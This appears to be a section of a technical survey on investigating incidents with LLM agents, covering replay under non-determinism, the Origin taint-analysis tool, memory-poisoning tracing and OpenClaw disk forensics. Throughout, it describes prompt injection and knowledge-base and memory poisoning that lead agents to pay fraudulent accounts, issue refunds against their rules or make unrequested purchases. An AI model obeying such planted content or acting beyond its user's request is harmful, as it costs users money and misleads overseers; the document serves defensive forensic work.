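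### Why the same request gets different answers

All these comparisons need repeated runs because a model's answers vary, even at temperature zero, where the server should always choose the most likely next word. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models the same questions ten times at this setting, with a fixed seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). On college maths, GPT-4o gave the same multiple-choice answer all ten times for only half the questions, and it never wrote exactly the same text all ten times. On simple logic puzzles, it gave the same answer every time for 99.6% of the questions. Longer outputs varied more, which matters for agents because they write a lot. These models are now old, and current ones may have different rates. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026)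 found that 1% to 7% of outputs varied at temperature zero, depending on the task.

The main suspected cause is batching. A server groups customers' requests to use its chips more efficiently, and this changes how it rounds its sums. Different hardware can change the rounding too. Models commonly use 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits, so these small differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

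Atil and colleagues couldn't inspect the hosted servers, but when they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed-ups, its answers stopped varying. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar contrast in 2026. When they repeated calls, none of the four to a hosted model gave the same output, while all 34 on a server they controlled did. The hosted calls used a temperature of 1, and the service may have ignored the seed, so this is weak evidence about batching in particular, but it does show what a customer can expect when trying to reproduce a call.

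Better serving software can remove much of the variation, as the Thinking Machines Lab experiment showed. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) names two other methods for reducing it, LLM-42 and CoRun. These are useful mainly to organisations that run their own models. If such an organisation had kept the weights, the software version and the seeds, an investigator could generate the March answer again and check that the trace recorded it correctly. Customers of a hosted service may not even be able to set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that it could not be set for GPT-5.

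Even if runs were perfectly reproducible, an investigator would need to run each version many times with different seeds to see how often it ends in the harmful action. If deleting a sentence changes the agent's behavior in one pair of runs, the sentence may have been important, or the agent may have been so close to choosing differently that deleting a comma would have had the same effect.

Sometimes the provider has retired the model version before the investigation starts. Playback, full replay and tests of a repaired tool still work because they use stored answers, but the investigator can no longer sample the old model. They can test a newer one, but the result applies only to that model. If the newer model never pays the fraudulent account, it may just be better at spotting fraud. If it does pay, this shows that the email can have this effect on a related model, which is helpful but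 weaker evidence than a test on the original model.

The investigator may not even know which version of the model the agent used, because the name in the trace may stay the same when the model changes. Luan and colleagues recorded only such a name, which they say doesn't identify a fixed version. A company that uses a model with downloadable weights can avoid both problems by keeping a copy.

### Testing one suspect sentence

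Suppose the fraudulent email gives the account ending 2207 and then adds, "Your finance team has already approved this change." The investigator suspects that this sentence persuaded the agent not to check the supplier register. Deleting the account number would be a poor test, because the agent can't pay an account it has never seen. The payments would stop whatever had persuaded the agent to make them. So both versions of the email should keep the number, and the test goes like this:

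1. Restore the run to the first model call that reads the email, with the rest of the context exactly as recorded.
2. Make a second version in which a neutral sentence of about the same length replaces the suspect one.
3. Run each version 20 times on the same model with the same settings, using sandboxed tools and the supplier register as it stood in March.
4. Count the runs in which the agent requests a payment to the account ending 2207.

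The re-run should start at the first call that reads the email. By a later step, the model may have written "finance has approved this" in its own plan, and removing the sentence from the email would leave that copy in place. Alternating between the two versions also helps, because any change in the provider's service during the test then affects both.

Say the agent pays in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 0 of 20 without it. (All the results in this example are invented.) Twenty runs give only a rough idea of the underlying rate, and a 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show how rough. For a harmful share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

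```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
```

This gives intervals of about 48% to 85% with the sentence and 0% to 16% without it. The intervals are far apart, so the sentence almost certainly matters. The runs don't show that the agent never pays without the sentence, since a payment rate of 10%, which is within the second interval, could easily produce no payments in 20 runs.

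Now suppose the counts are 3 of 20 and 0 of 20. If the sentence had no effect, chance alone would put all three payments in the same group about 23% of the time (the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). This result is inconclusive, because the sentence may do nothing, or it may create a serious risk that 20 runs are too few to reveal. Counts of 6 of 40 and 0 of 40 would be considerably stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.03. The investigator should choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks convincing will too often blame something that had no effect.

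A clear result supports the claim that the sentence makes this model more likely to pay in this setting. Suppose longer testing put the payment rates at 70% with the sentence and 10% without it. In 100 runs with the sentence, the agent would pay 70 times, and at most 10 of those payments would have happened anyway, so the sentence would have made the difference in at least 60. The March payment was probably one of those, but no number of new runs can prove that it was or show who wrote the email.

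The result also applies to the incident only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a model and with simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of a snapshot at each of 24 points. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot left out the position of the random-number generator, so all five copies started with the generator in the same wrong position. Saving that position removed every difference.

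In the payout test, an error like this would affect both versions equally, so the comparison would still be fair, though it might describe a slightly different situation from the one in March. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed methods that run interventions, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, and found none that report how well their restored runs match the originals.

### When either of two passages is enough

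Removing one passage at a time can fail badly if the attacker has planted the same message twice. Suppose the claim about the finance team's approval appears in the email and again in the attached invoice. The investigator might get these (invented) results:

| What the agent reads | Runs that pay the account ending 2207 |
|---|---|
| Both passages | 14 of 20 |
| Only the passage in the invoice | 14 of 20 |
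| Only the passage in the email | 13 of 20 |
| Neither passage | 0 of 20 |

The fourth version shows that either passage is enough to trigger the payments, whereas the first three alone would suggest that neither mattered. Attackers have reason to repeat themselves, so an investigator should first remove everything from the suspect source at once. If the payments stop, they can put the passages back one at a time. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten passages have 1,024 combinations.

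*Causal Agent Replay* handles interacting causes with Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide credit among several contributors. It adds the causes one at a time in different orders and averages how much each one changes the outcome. Suppose the payment rate is 0% with neither passage and 70% with either or both. The passage added first then raises the rate by 70 points and the second adds nothing, so each passage averages 35 points over the two orders.

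The paper checks this method on the opposite case, an artificial example that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Testing those steps separately makes each look fully responsible, so the total comes to about twice what it should. The Shapley calculation gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the equal split built into the example. But for an incident report, the four counts in the table are probably more useful than two scores of 35, which could also come from two passages that each contribute half the effect.

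### Choosing which steps to re-run

All of this assumes that the investigator already suspects a particular step. If they don't, *Causal Agent Replay* can search for the decisive step by having the model decide again at each step and running forward from there. Changing an early decision also changes later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The method therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference. In its demonstration, a customer-support agent reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and give a refund. The method identifies the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later step where it called the refund tool.

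In a search like this, re-running each of 60 steps 20 times takes 1,200 runs, and each may involve many model calls. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) tried to predict which events matter without re-running anything. Their June 2026 predictor, BranchPoint-Latent, scores each event on 13 features, such as how many later events depend on it and whether it introduces something new. They trained it on the results of replays that had removed one event at a time. Testing only the five highest-scoring events would cut the 1,200 runs to 100.

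On kinds of trace that it hadn't seen in training, the predictor's top five contained 93% of the events that replay would have ranked highest, up from 73% for a simpler linear version. That is impressive, but the task was easier than an investigation because most of the traces came from adapted question-answering and similar datasets, and the replays were deterministic. On Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs with human labels, a version of the method trained on those labels ranked the decisive step first in 37% of the automatically generated runs and 24% of the hand-built ones. The predictor could also inherit replay's problem with redundant causes. If an attacker has planted two copies of a passage, removing only one changes nothing, so the training data would mark both as unimportant. The predictor is best used to decide which events to test first.

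The experiments with this predictor, SymTrace, DoVer, REFLECT, MASIF and ReplayRCA all involved agents that made their own mistakes, with no attacker. An attacked agent, however, may look as if it is working well. The bookkeeping agent finished its task, reported no errors and did what it had said it would do, so SymTrace's symptom rules might find nothing suspicious in its trace. DoVer and ReplayRCA start from runs that someone has already marked as failed, but the company would have marked this one as a success until the supplier complained.

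Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined attacks in a collection of 24,000 finished agent runs but did not re-run them. In 85% of the runs where an attack led to an unsafe action, the malicious content had arrived in an outside service's response. The collection's designers had placed the attack in such responses in 85% of the tasks, so the result doesn't suggest that service responses are especially dangerous. *Causal Agent Replay* comes closest to testing replay on an attack, in its demonstration with the support agent and the injected refund request. But that demonstration used mock tools, and the paper measures the method's accuracy only on artificial models of cause and effect.

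## GPT-Researcher: finding where poisoned content entered

The replay methods described so far need a detailed record of what the agent read, but many agents log only the main stages of each run. An investigator with such a log may conclude that the agent read something malicious without knowing which part of the program let it in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for this problem called Origin, which analyses the agent's source code without running the agent.

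Their main example uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that takes a question, gathers material and writes a report. According to the *Local Documents* page of the project's documentation, the agent can work from a folder of the user's own files, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, or combine them with web pages.

### Three suspects and a thin log

A user asked GPT-Researcher whether Nvidia's stock price was going up and got a report containing false information, although the user's other tasks had gone well. The run had used both the web and a knowledge base, in this case the folder of local documents. The analyst therefore had three possible causes to consider. The model might have hallucinated (made up) the information, someone might have manipulated a web page that the agent read, or someone might have poisoned the knowledge base by planting false content in one of its files.

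The user supplied the finished report, the source code and a trajectory log, a record of the stages the agent went through. Simplified, part of the log looks like this:

```
20:43:26  Starting research for query: Is Nvidia stock price going up?
20:43:36  request to the model provider: "200 OK"
20:43:36  Research outline planned: [list of searches]
20:43:46  URL: [address of a CNN markets page]
```

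Cai, Kim and Liu report that this log was enough to exclude hallucination and manipulated web pages, but they don't explain how. "200 OK" shows only that the provider answered the request. The analyst can use the address to open the page and look for the false claim, but the page may have changed since the run. The analyst could test for hallucination by asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same false answer, the documents may not have caused it. The rest of the example depends on these two exclusions, so a real investigation would need better evidence for them.

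With only the knowledge base left, the analyst looked for the compromise entry point. Cai, Kim and Liu define this as the function call whose return value first brought the malicious data into the application, and identify it by function name, source file and line number. The log contained none of these details because it recorded the agent's activities, such as planning an outline, but not the function calls that carried them out. Developers often don't log such calls because they don't foresee that anyone will need them, or because fuller logging would slow the program or expose private data.

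The user needs to know the entry point because they may have to find one poisoned file among hundreds. If the program logged the inputs to that call, the log will contain the file's name. If it didn't, the developers at least learn where to add a logging statement.

### From 1,895 candidates to 1,518

The analyst then used taint analysis on the source code to follow untrusted data through the program. This technique marks the data where it enters, called the source. When the program copies marked data or combines it with other data, the result is marked too. The analyst can then see whether marked data reaches a sink, the place where it does harm. Here the sink was the code that wrote the false report to a PDF. The analyst used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

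GPT-Researcher's code contained 1,895 function calls that might have brought in untrusted content. To narrow them down, the analyst searched the code for the statement that prints the log message "Starting research for", found the functions that call it, and discarded every candidate on a program path that couldn't reach them. This removed only a fifth of the candidates, leaving 1,518, presumably because most of the agent's code is related to research.

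Checking the rest by hand would take hours, Cai, Kim and Liu estimate, because a single line reveals so little. The call that loaded the poisoned file looks like this:

```
ret_data = loader.load()
```

Nothing in it mentions a knowledge base, and in another program a function called `load` might fetch a web page. The analyst has to find where the program set `loader`, look through a table that maps each file type to a loader, and notice that the enclosing function is named `_load_document`.

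### Regions and the cross-layer dependency graph

Origin does much of this sorting automatically. It divides the program into regions, groups of variables that do the same kind of work for the agent. Cai, Kim and Liu use five:

| Region | What its code does |
|---|---|
| Perceiving (Per) | Receives input that the application didn't request, such as a user's question |
| Planning and acting (PA) | Handles the model's responses and contacts that the application starts, such as fetching a web page |
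| Recalling and reflecting (RR) | Reads or writes the application's own stores, such as its memory or knowledge base |
| Prompt kitchen (PK) | Assembles the text that goes to the model |
| Unknown (UNK) | Does anything else, such as reading settings or handling errors |

To assign the regions, Origin needs a table from the developers that labels functions as "external" if they exchange information with a user, a website or the model, and "internal" if they use the memory or knowledge base. It spreads these labels along the program's possible data paths, forward from calls that read a source and backward from calls that write to one. Origin also labels code that assembles prompts, but that label stays within its function. Nine rules then turn the labels into regions. For example, a function that only reads internal sources and doesn't assemble prompts goes into the recalling and reflecting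 region.

The result is a cross-layer dependency graph. The lower layer contains the program's variables, with an arrow wherever data can pass from one to another. The upper layer contains the functions, each with its region, and links connect every function to the variables inside it. An analyst can therefore ask about regions and get an answer about particular variables. The graph resembles the one BackTracker builds for a computer intrusion, but BackTracker's arrows come from logged events. An arrow in Origin's graph means that data could take that route in some run, whether or not it did in the incident.

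### From a region to a variable

The analyst's first query asked whether data from the knowledge base could reach a prompt, and whether data from a prompt could reach the agent's actions:

```
CHECK (PK DEPENDS_ON RR) AND (PA DEPENDS_ON PK)
```

Origin returned a graph of 135 functions, with 8 in the recalling region, 41 in the prompt kitchen and 64 in planning and acting. When Cai, Kim and Liu classified the whole program by hand, they found only 18 functions that belonged purely to the prompt kitchen and four that spanned several regions, so Origin had misplaced at least 19 of the 41. These errors mattered little here because the analyst needed to examine only the other two groups.

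To find the sink, the analyst searched the 64 planning and acting functions for names containing "write" and hid most of the connections, which reduced the graph to 10 functions. One of these, `write_md_to_pdf`, contained the call that produced the PDF. To find the source, the analyst looked through the 8 recalling functions. Three of them loaded documents: one from local files, one from cloud storage and one from data already in memory. The user had said the files were local, so the source was probably `loader.load()`.

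The second query used the numbers that Origin had given to the two calls:

```
CHECK node.30064773841 DEPENDS_ON node.30064778131
```

The first number is the PDF call and the second is `loader.load()`. Origin found four routes between them, including the one the malicious content had taken through 19 functions. All four start at the same call, so the entry point doesn't depend on which route is right. But the analyst had already chosen `loader.load()` from the function names and the user's description, and the second query only confirmed that its data could reach the PDF. Origin made the search much shorter, but the analyst still had to judge which call was the entry point.

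The result also doesn't identify the poisoned file, since every local file passes through the same line and the log hadn't recorded the file names. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that could help find it. The tool is called RAGOrigin but is unrelated despite the similar name. It works on systems that retrieve texts from a collection and give them to a model. Starting from a question and the wrong answer, it takes the texts in batches, beginning with those most similar to the question, and checks whether each batch makes the model repeat the error. It stops after enough batches don't. It then scores each text it has examined on its similarity to the question, its relevance and how likely it makes the wrong answer, and separates the high scores from the low ones.

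In tests on five collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. The tests mostly used short factual questions, and a long report that combines many searches may be harder to trace. RAGOrigin flags whole texts, but *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method for locating the suspicious characters within a retrieved passage.

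### Eight incidents and the work behind them

Cai, Kim and Liu tried Origin on eight incidents in five applications. Besides GPT-Researcher, the applications were Quivr (a chat assistant), aider (a coding assistant), and MetaGPT and SWE-agent (which develop software). In each incident the analyst was left with only the correct candidate. The last column of the table gives the share of the graph's variables that remained after a region query. Three of the Quivr attacks had two phases and needed a region query for each phase.

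| Application | Attack | Entry point | Variables left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Prompt injection | Getting a web search result | 36% |
| GPT-Researcher | Knowledge-base poisoning | Loading a document | 30% |
| Quivr | Memory poisoning | Receiving a chat message | 8% and 6% |
| Quivr | Knowledge-base poisoning | Receiving an uploaded file | 16% and 11% |
| Quivr | Prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning | Fetching a web page | 19% and 6% |
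| aider | Prompt injection | Reading a code file | 34% |
| MetaGPT | Prompt injection | Reading a specification file | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Prompt injection | Fetching a GitHub issue | 10% |

The region queries therefore reduced the part of the graph to inspect by 64% to 94%. Three established taint analysers performed poorly on the same incidents, even though Cai, Kim and Liu gave them the correct source and sink, so they only had to confirm the flow between the two. Joern and CodeQL failed every time, and Pysa succeeded once, by a looser standard. The analysers often lost the flow when they couldn't determine which function a call would reach, or when the program saved data to a file or database and read it back later.

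These results show that Origin can represent the right answer in a range of programs. They are weaker evidence of how well an ordinary analyst would do, because the researchers used the tool themselves on incidents with known answers. They also didn't time investigations with and without Origin. Eight incidents are too few to estimate how often an analyst would choose a plausible but wrong function from the graph.

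Origin also needs people to label the code beforehand. Only 2.4% to 8.9% of each application's functions end up with a label, including 41 of 607 in GPT-Researcher. But to find those 41, a developer has to consider all 353 functions that call built-in or library code directly. Cai, Kim and Liu use a language model to draft and explain the labels. The model left 19% of the functions undecided across the five applications. It proposed no internal labels for GPT-Researcher, so a person had to supply all six. An investigation of a poisoned knowledge base depends on these internal labels.

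In a test, four people each labelled functions for ten minutes by hand and for ten minutes with the model's drafts. The drafts made all four faster, by 15% to 75%, and raised their accuracy to between 89% and 100%, though four people is a very small group. Developers label an application once and can reuse the labels in later investigations. Origin built GPT-Researcher's graph in about 19 seconds and answered queries in a fraction of a second.

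### Agents that choose their own next step

Origin covers applications whose source code fixes the workflow, such as GPT-Researcher, which plans, then gathers material, then writes. Cai, Kim and Liu exclude agents such as OpenClaw, whose model decides after each step what to do next. The code of such an agent shows which tools the model could call but not which one it called in the incident, so static analysis generally can't identify the tool that brought in the malicious data. Origin can also miss a route when a framework such as LangChain chooses which function to call at run time.

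The boundary isn't completely sharp. SWE-agent also has a loop where the model picks the next tool, but in the incident the malicious GitHub issue arrived before the loop started and the harmful code change took effect after it ended. Origin could follow the data through the loop without information about the model's choices inside it.

When an agent chooses its own actions, the investigator needs a record of the run itself. *LMLineage* (2026) demonstrates a method that estimates how much of each sentence in an agent's output comes from each earlier input. In one example, an agent has executed a destructive command, and the investigator clicks on the responsible sentence to find the web page fragment that led to it. The paper also applies the method to a real OpenClaw session, but does not report how often it traces an attack correctly.

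### When the planting and the harm are in different runs

The Quivr memory attack spanned two sessions, like the earlier example of the landlord's bank account. In the first, the attacker sent a chat message containing false information, which Quivr saved in its chat history. In the second, the user asked about Nvidia's stock price, and Quivr retrieved the false information and used it in the answer. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes similar attacks that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories. The assistants could use these memories after the original malicious content was gone.

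*MemoryDojo* (2026) expresses the dependence between sessions in a formula:

```
c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)
```

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, M_{t−1} is the memory at the end of the previous session, ρ is the retrieval method, and c_t is what the agent retrieves. Suppose the attacker planted a false note in session 2 and it did harm in session 9. A faithful replay of session 9 has to start from M_8, which already contains the note, so it can't show how the note got there. If the investigator starts from a clean memory instead, the harm should disappear. That would suggest that the memory was involved, but it wouldn't show who or what changed it.

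The trace may not even show that the agent read a memory, because some software adds memories to the model's context without a tool call. Leong (2026) notes in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* that existing logging standards allow developers to record this retrieval as a separate event.

An investigator with copies of the memory saved after each session could run the agent on the harmful question several times with each copy, in order, to look for the first copy that produces the false answer, then replay the session that created it. Using a history of each memory entry would be quicker. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes attaching a signed record of origin to every entry, with links to the earlier entries from which the model derived it.

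*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which applies taint analysis to traces instead of code. When an agent saves content to memory, NeuroTaint saves a label identifying its source, then restores the label when the agent retrieves the content. In one test, an agent stored a document's financial forecast on day 1 and copied it into a report on day 4. NeuroTaint traced the report back to the document, but a baseline tool that saw only the later session could not.

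NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 real flows of untrusted content in its own benchmark and raised 16 false alarms in another 200 scenarios. It missed two of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents. It has to label content as it enters memory, so it can't trace content that arrived before it was installed. When untrusted content might have influenced an action without appearing in it, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way without that content. Actually re-running the agent with the content removed would be stronger evidence than this prediction.

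Origin analysed the two sessions of the Quivr attack separately. The analyst first traced the false answer back to a call that read the `chat_history` table, then searched for code that could write to that table and found the function that receives chat messages. The analyst had assumed that the attacker used the chat interface, because changing the database directly would have required credentials and detailed knowledge of the system. This is reasonable, but the code can't confirm it. The evidence was firmer in the Quivr attack that began with a web page, because the log showed that the page had gone into the knowledge base from which the agent later retrieved the false content.

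### Combining Origin with replay

Origin shows which routes malicious content could have taken, and a replay can show which one it took. In the GPT-Researcher case, Origin identified `loader.load()` as a call worth recording. A developer could mark it as a boundary in a tool like Chronicle, so later traces would contain each file's name and text.

Replay could sometimes recover the missing file name from an old run too. Suppose the company had recorded the run's model calls and web pages but not its file reads. The analyst could add a statement before `loader.load()` that prints the file name, then run a full replay to get the name of every file the software loaded. The analyst would need a copy of the document folder as it was on the day of the run, because a user might have deleted the suspicious file since then.

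A list of loaded files still wouldn't show which one caused the false report. To find the cause, the analyst could remove one suspect file at a time, repeat the run with the same recorded web pages, and make the kind of comparison described for SymTrace. If the knowledge base holds hundreds of documents, the analyst could use RAGOrigin's scores to choose which to remove first.

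## OpenClaw: what an agent leaves on disk

Chronicle and SymTrace have to be in place before an incident, and Origin needs someone to label the agent's code. An investigator may instead receive a computer that nobody prepared, and have to work with whatever the agent's software saved for its own purposes. *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the data left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine.

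Users write to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A central program called the gateway passes each message to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. These calls can run commands, control a web browser, send email or change a calendar. The gateway runs all day, so the agent can also act on a schedule. The agent can start helper agents, called subagents, for parts of a job. Gruber and Hilgert mention users who reported that OpenClaw had started purchases without their knowledge. In a case like that, the investigator has to find out what the agent did and whether anyone asked for it.

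### Comparing disk images

Gruber and Hilgert tested OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 in a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They first read the source code to learn where the program keeps its data. Then they performed one action at a time, such as installing the agent, setting it up, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and starting subagents. After each action they saved a copy of the whole disk and used a program to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps since the previous copy. They filtered out the operating system's routine changes, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had typed.

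This method, differential forensic analysis, is good at tying files to actions because Gruber and Hilgert know what happened between any two copies. But they don't state how many times they repeated each action, and none of the actions they list is an attack. They examined only the disk, not network traffic, the computer's working memory or OpenClaw's companion devices. They also didn't test how long the files last in normal use.

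### The files and what they can show

OpenClaw keeps nearly everything in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. It writes its runtime logs to a temporary folder elsewhere.

| Files | Contents | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and its backups | Model, messaging channels, permissions | What the agent could do, and roughly when that changed |
| Credentials | Keys and login tokens for model providers and messaging accounts | Which accounts the agent could use |
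| Session transcripts | Messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results | What people asked for and what the agent did, in order |
| Session index | Model, channel and transcript file for each session | Which transcript belongs to which conversation |
| Workspace and memory notes | The agent's persona, facts about the user, saved notes | What the agent could have known |
| Memory database | Pieces of the notes, indexed for search | What a search of its memory could have found |
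| Received media | Images, voice messages and other files from the user | What the user sent besides text |
| Schedule and run history | Planned jobs and the outcome of each run | Whether an action came from a schedule |
| Subagent registry | Each subagent's task, start and end | Which work the agent delegated |
| Runtime logs | Stages of each run, start and end of tool calls | Whether the transcript is missing something |

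The session transcripts hold the most information. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, so an investigator can pair the two even when other events come between them. The result of a command may include how long the command ran and whether it reported an error. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, which stays on the disk.

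The runtime logs provide a second record of the tool calls. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. The investigator has to be quick, because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts up. Restarting the program to look around could therefore destroy the evidence. Working on a copy of the disk avoids this risk.

When an agent starts a subagent, it writes the subagent's instructions, but the subagent's transcript labels them as coming from the user. An investigator who reads only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction they never gave. To trace the instructions to the parent agent, the investigator has to find the call in the parent's transcript that started the subagent.

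The user may not have seen everything in the file. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw sends the user only the text marked as final and withholds the reasoning and tool details. So even if the agent's reasoning includes a plan to buy something, that doesn't show the user knew about it.

### Five classes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort the artefacts, as forensic analysts call such leftover files and records, into five classes. The rent case, in which a web page planted a landlord's false bank details in an agent's notes, could supply an example of each:

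- Reasoning and cognition: the model writes that the landlord has changed banks, so it will use the new account.
- Identity and configuration: a setting allows the agent to make payments without asking for approval.
- Knowledge and recall: a memory file contains the note with the false account number.
- Communication and input/output: a Telegram message asks the agent to pay the rent, with the sender's name and account ID in its header.
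- Actions and effects: a tool call requests the payment, and its result contains the bank's confirmation.

A single transcript can contain several classes of evidence. Gruber and Hilgert describe the reasoning as the closest approximation to an agent's intent. But a model's stated reasons can be misleading, so the saved note and the payment request are firmer evidence.

The five classes also covered all the artefacts in two earlier forensic studies, one of the ChatGPT mobile app and one of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents. This was a fairly easy test for such broad classes, and the empty classes were more informative. The ChatGPT app left no reasoning or action records on the phone, as one might expect from a chat app whose model runs elsewhere. The AutoGen study had the same two gaps even though AutoGen does run agents, partly because the researchers hadn't considered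 reasoning or structured action records as types of evidence. An investigator can avoid that oversight by using the five classes as a checklist.

### The same request can leave different files

Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions in OpenClaw and held everything they could control fixed. The configuration files, credential stores and folder layout stayed the same, but the model's reasoning, its sequence of tool calls and the notes it wrote to memory varied.

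When a user asks for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job, or it might edit `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of things for it to check periodically. The user could get the same reminder either way, but an investigator would find different evidence. A scheduled job has an entry in the schedule and, once it has run, its own history file. A heartbeat task runs inside the main conversation, so any record of it should be in that transcript.

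Gruber and Hilgert say that the choice depended on the context the model received, so the example doesn't clearly show one input producing two outputs. They identify three sources of variation: randomness in the model's output, small differences in the context that OpenClaw assembles, and outside services that return different results each time. The study establishes that the traces vary, but it doesn't separate these sources or report how often each kind of trace changed. Khatchadourian's compliance agent was doing a different job, but its sequence of calls changed on most alerts, which suggests that the variation can be large.

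The study also lists "file creation patterns" among the things that stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the reminder example, but both can hold if the software determines where a scheduled job is saved and what its entry looks like, while the model determines whether to create one.

### Testing an explanation in the laboratory

Whether a trace is written by fixed rules or depends on the model affects what an investigator can learn by re-enacting an incident. Suppose `HEARTBEAT.md` contains a line telling the agent to email the user's calendar to an outside address every morning. The transcript is missing, and the user denies having asked for this. The investigator sets up a copy of the machine and sends the request as a user would, but the agent creates a scheduled job and leaves `HEARTBEAT.md` unchanged.

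With ordinary software, that would be good evidence against the idea that the user made the request. Here it is only one sample of what the model might do. Nor would an edit to `HEARTBEAT.md` have proved that the user asked, since an instruction hidden in a web page might have led to the same edit. The investigator needs to try both explanations many times. The results (invented here) might be:

| Source of the instruction | Runs that edit `HEARTBEAT.md` | Runs that create a scheduled job |
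|---|---|---|
| A message from the user | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A web page the agent reads | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The edit is about equally unusual under both explanations, so it barely helps the investigator choose between them. If the web page had produced the edit in 18 of 20 runs, the edit would be 4.5 times as likely under that explanation as under the other (90% against 20%). That would be substantial evidence for the web page, but the investigator would still have to consider how plausible each explanation was beforehand. A user who had sent the same request last month would be a more likely suspect than one who had never used the calendar. The test also assumes that the copy has the right memory files and settings, since these can change the model's choice.

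Re-runs also show investigators where else to look. An investigator who has seen the agent set reminders in two ways will search both places, and won't conclude from an empty schedule that nobody set a reminder.

The usual forensic reasoning works better for traces that don't depend on the model. If this version of OpenClaw always saves a new Telegram connection in its configuration file, and neither the current file nor any backup contains one, probably nobody connected Telegram, unless someone edited the files or the relevant backup is gone. A few laboratory runs can establish a rule like this, but they need to use the same version, because OpenClaw's code was changing quickly during the study.

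Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *FALC*, a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave. They judge that investigators can establish an AI system's actions with existing techniques, but need new ones to link those actions to what a user typed. This is an expert classification rather than an experimental result, but the reminder example illustrates the problem, since the files may show what the agent scheduled without showing whose idea it was.

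### What the model read at a given step

A transcript would answer many of these questions, but it might not show the model's full input, because OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full context it assembles for each model call. The investigator has to rebuild that context from the transcript and other files, and the result can differ from the original in several ways.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches this limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact. It saves the summary in the transcript and leaves the full history on disk. An investigator can therefore fairly easily see where the summary begins to apply and compare it with the messages it replaced. The comparison may show that the summary omitted a warning, or presented an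 instruction from a web page as though the user had given it.

OpenClaw also has a process called pruning, which is harder to detect because it cuts old tool results from a request to the model without saving the shortened version. Suppose the agent reads a tenancy agreement with the landlord's correct account number at step 12, then sends the rent to a different account at step 40. The transcript still contains the agreement, so it looks as if the model ignored the correct number. But if OpenClaw had pruned that result by step 40, the model no longer had the number. The company would then need to change how OpenClaw manages context, because telling the model to read more carefully wouldn't help.

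The same gap can make a counterfactual replay misleading. If the investigator restarts the agent at step 40 with the full transcript, the model gets the correct account number back and may well pay the right person. The investigator might then conclude that the original payment was a fluke, even though the model had better information in the re-run.

Token counts can help show whether the model received the full history. OpenClaw's transcripts record usage figures with the model's messages. Suppose the full history before step 40, together with the standing instructions, comes to about 90,000 tokens, but the recorded input is 52,000. If that figure includes any text the provider had cached, which some services count separately, then the model can't have received all of it. The counts don't show which passages were missing.

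Memory files cause a different problem because they change over time. OpenClaw inserts the main memory file, `MEMORY.md`, into the agent's instructions. It also keeps daily notes and instructs the agent to read the two most recent ones at the start of each session. In the rent case, a false account number in a daily note from March would probably not enter the context in April unless the agent searched for it. If the number were in `MEMORY.md`, it would be in the context from the start, with no tool call showing that the agent had read it.

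The investigator can recover some earlier versions of these files from the transcripts, which contain the text that the agent read or wrote with its file tools. If the agent saved the landlord's details in March, the transcript for that session should contain both the web page and the new note. But if a user changes a memory file in a text editor, the transcript won't record it. File timestamps may show that a later edit happened, but they don't contain the old text.

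OpenClaw sometimes saves a report of which workspace files it inserted and how many characters each contributed. If the report lists 2,140 characters for `MEMORY.md` but the investigator's reconstructed version would have contributed 1,900, that version is wrong. A matching length wouldn't prove it right, because changing one digit of an account number leaves the length the same. Gruber and Hilgert found that these reports may be missing or cover only the latest state.

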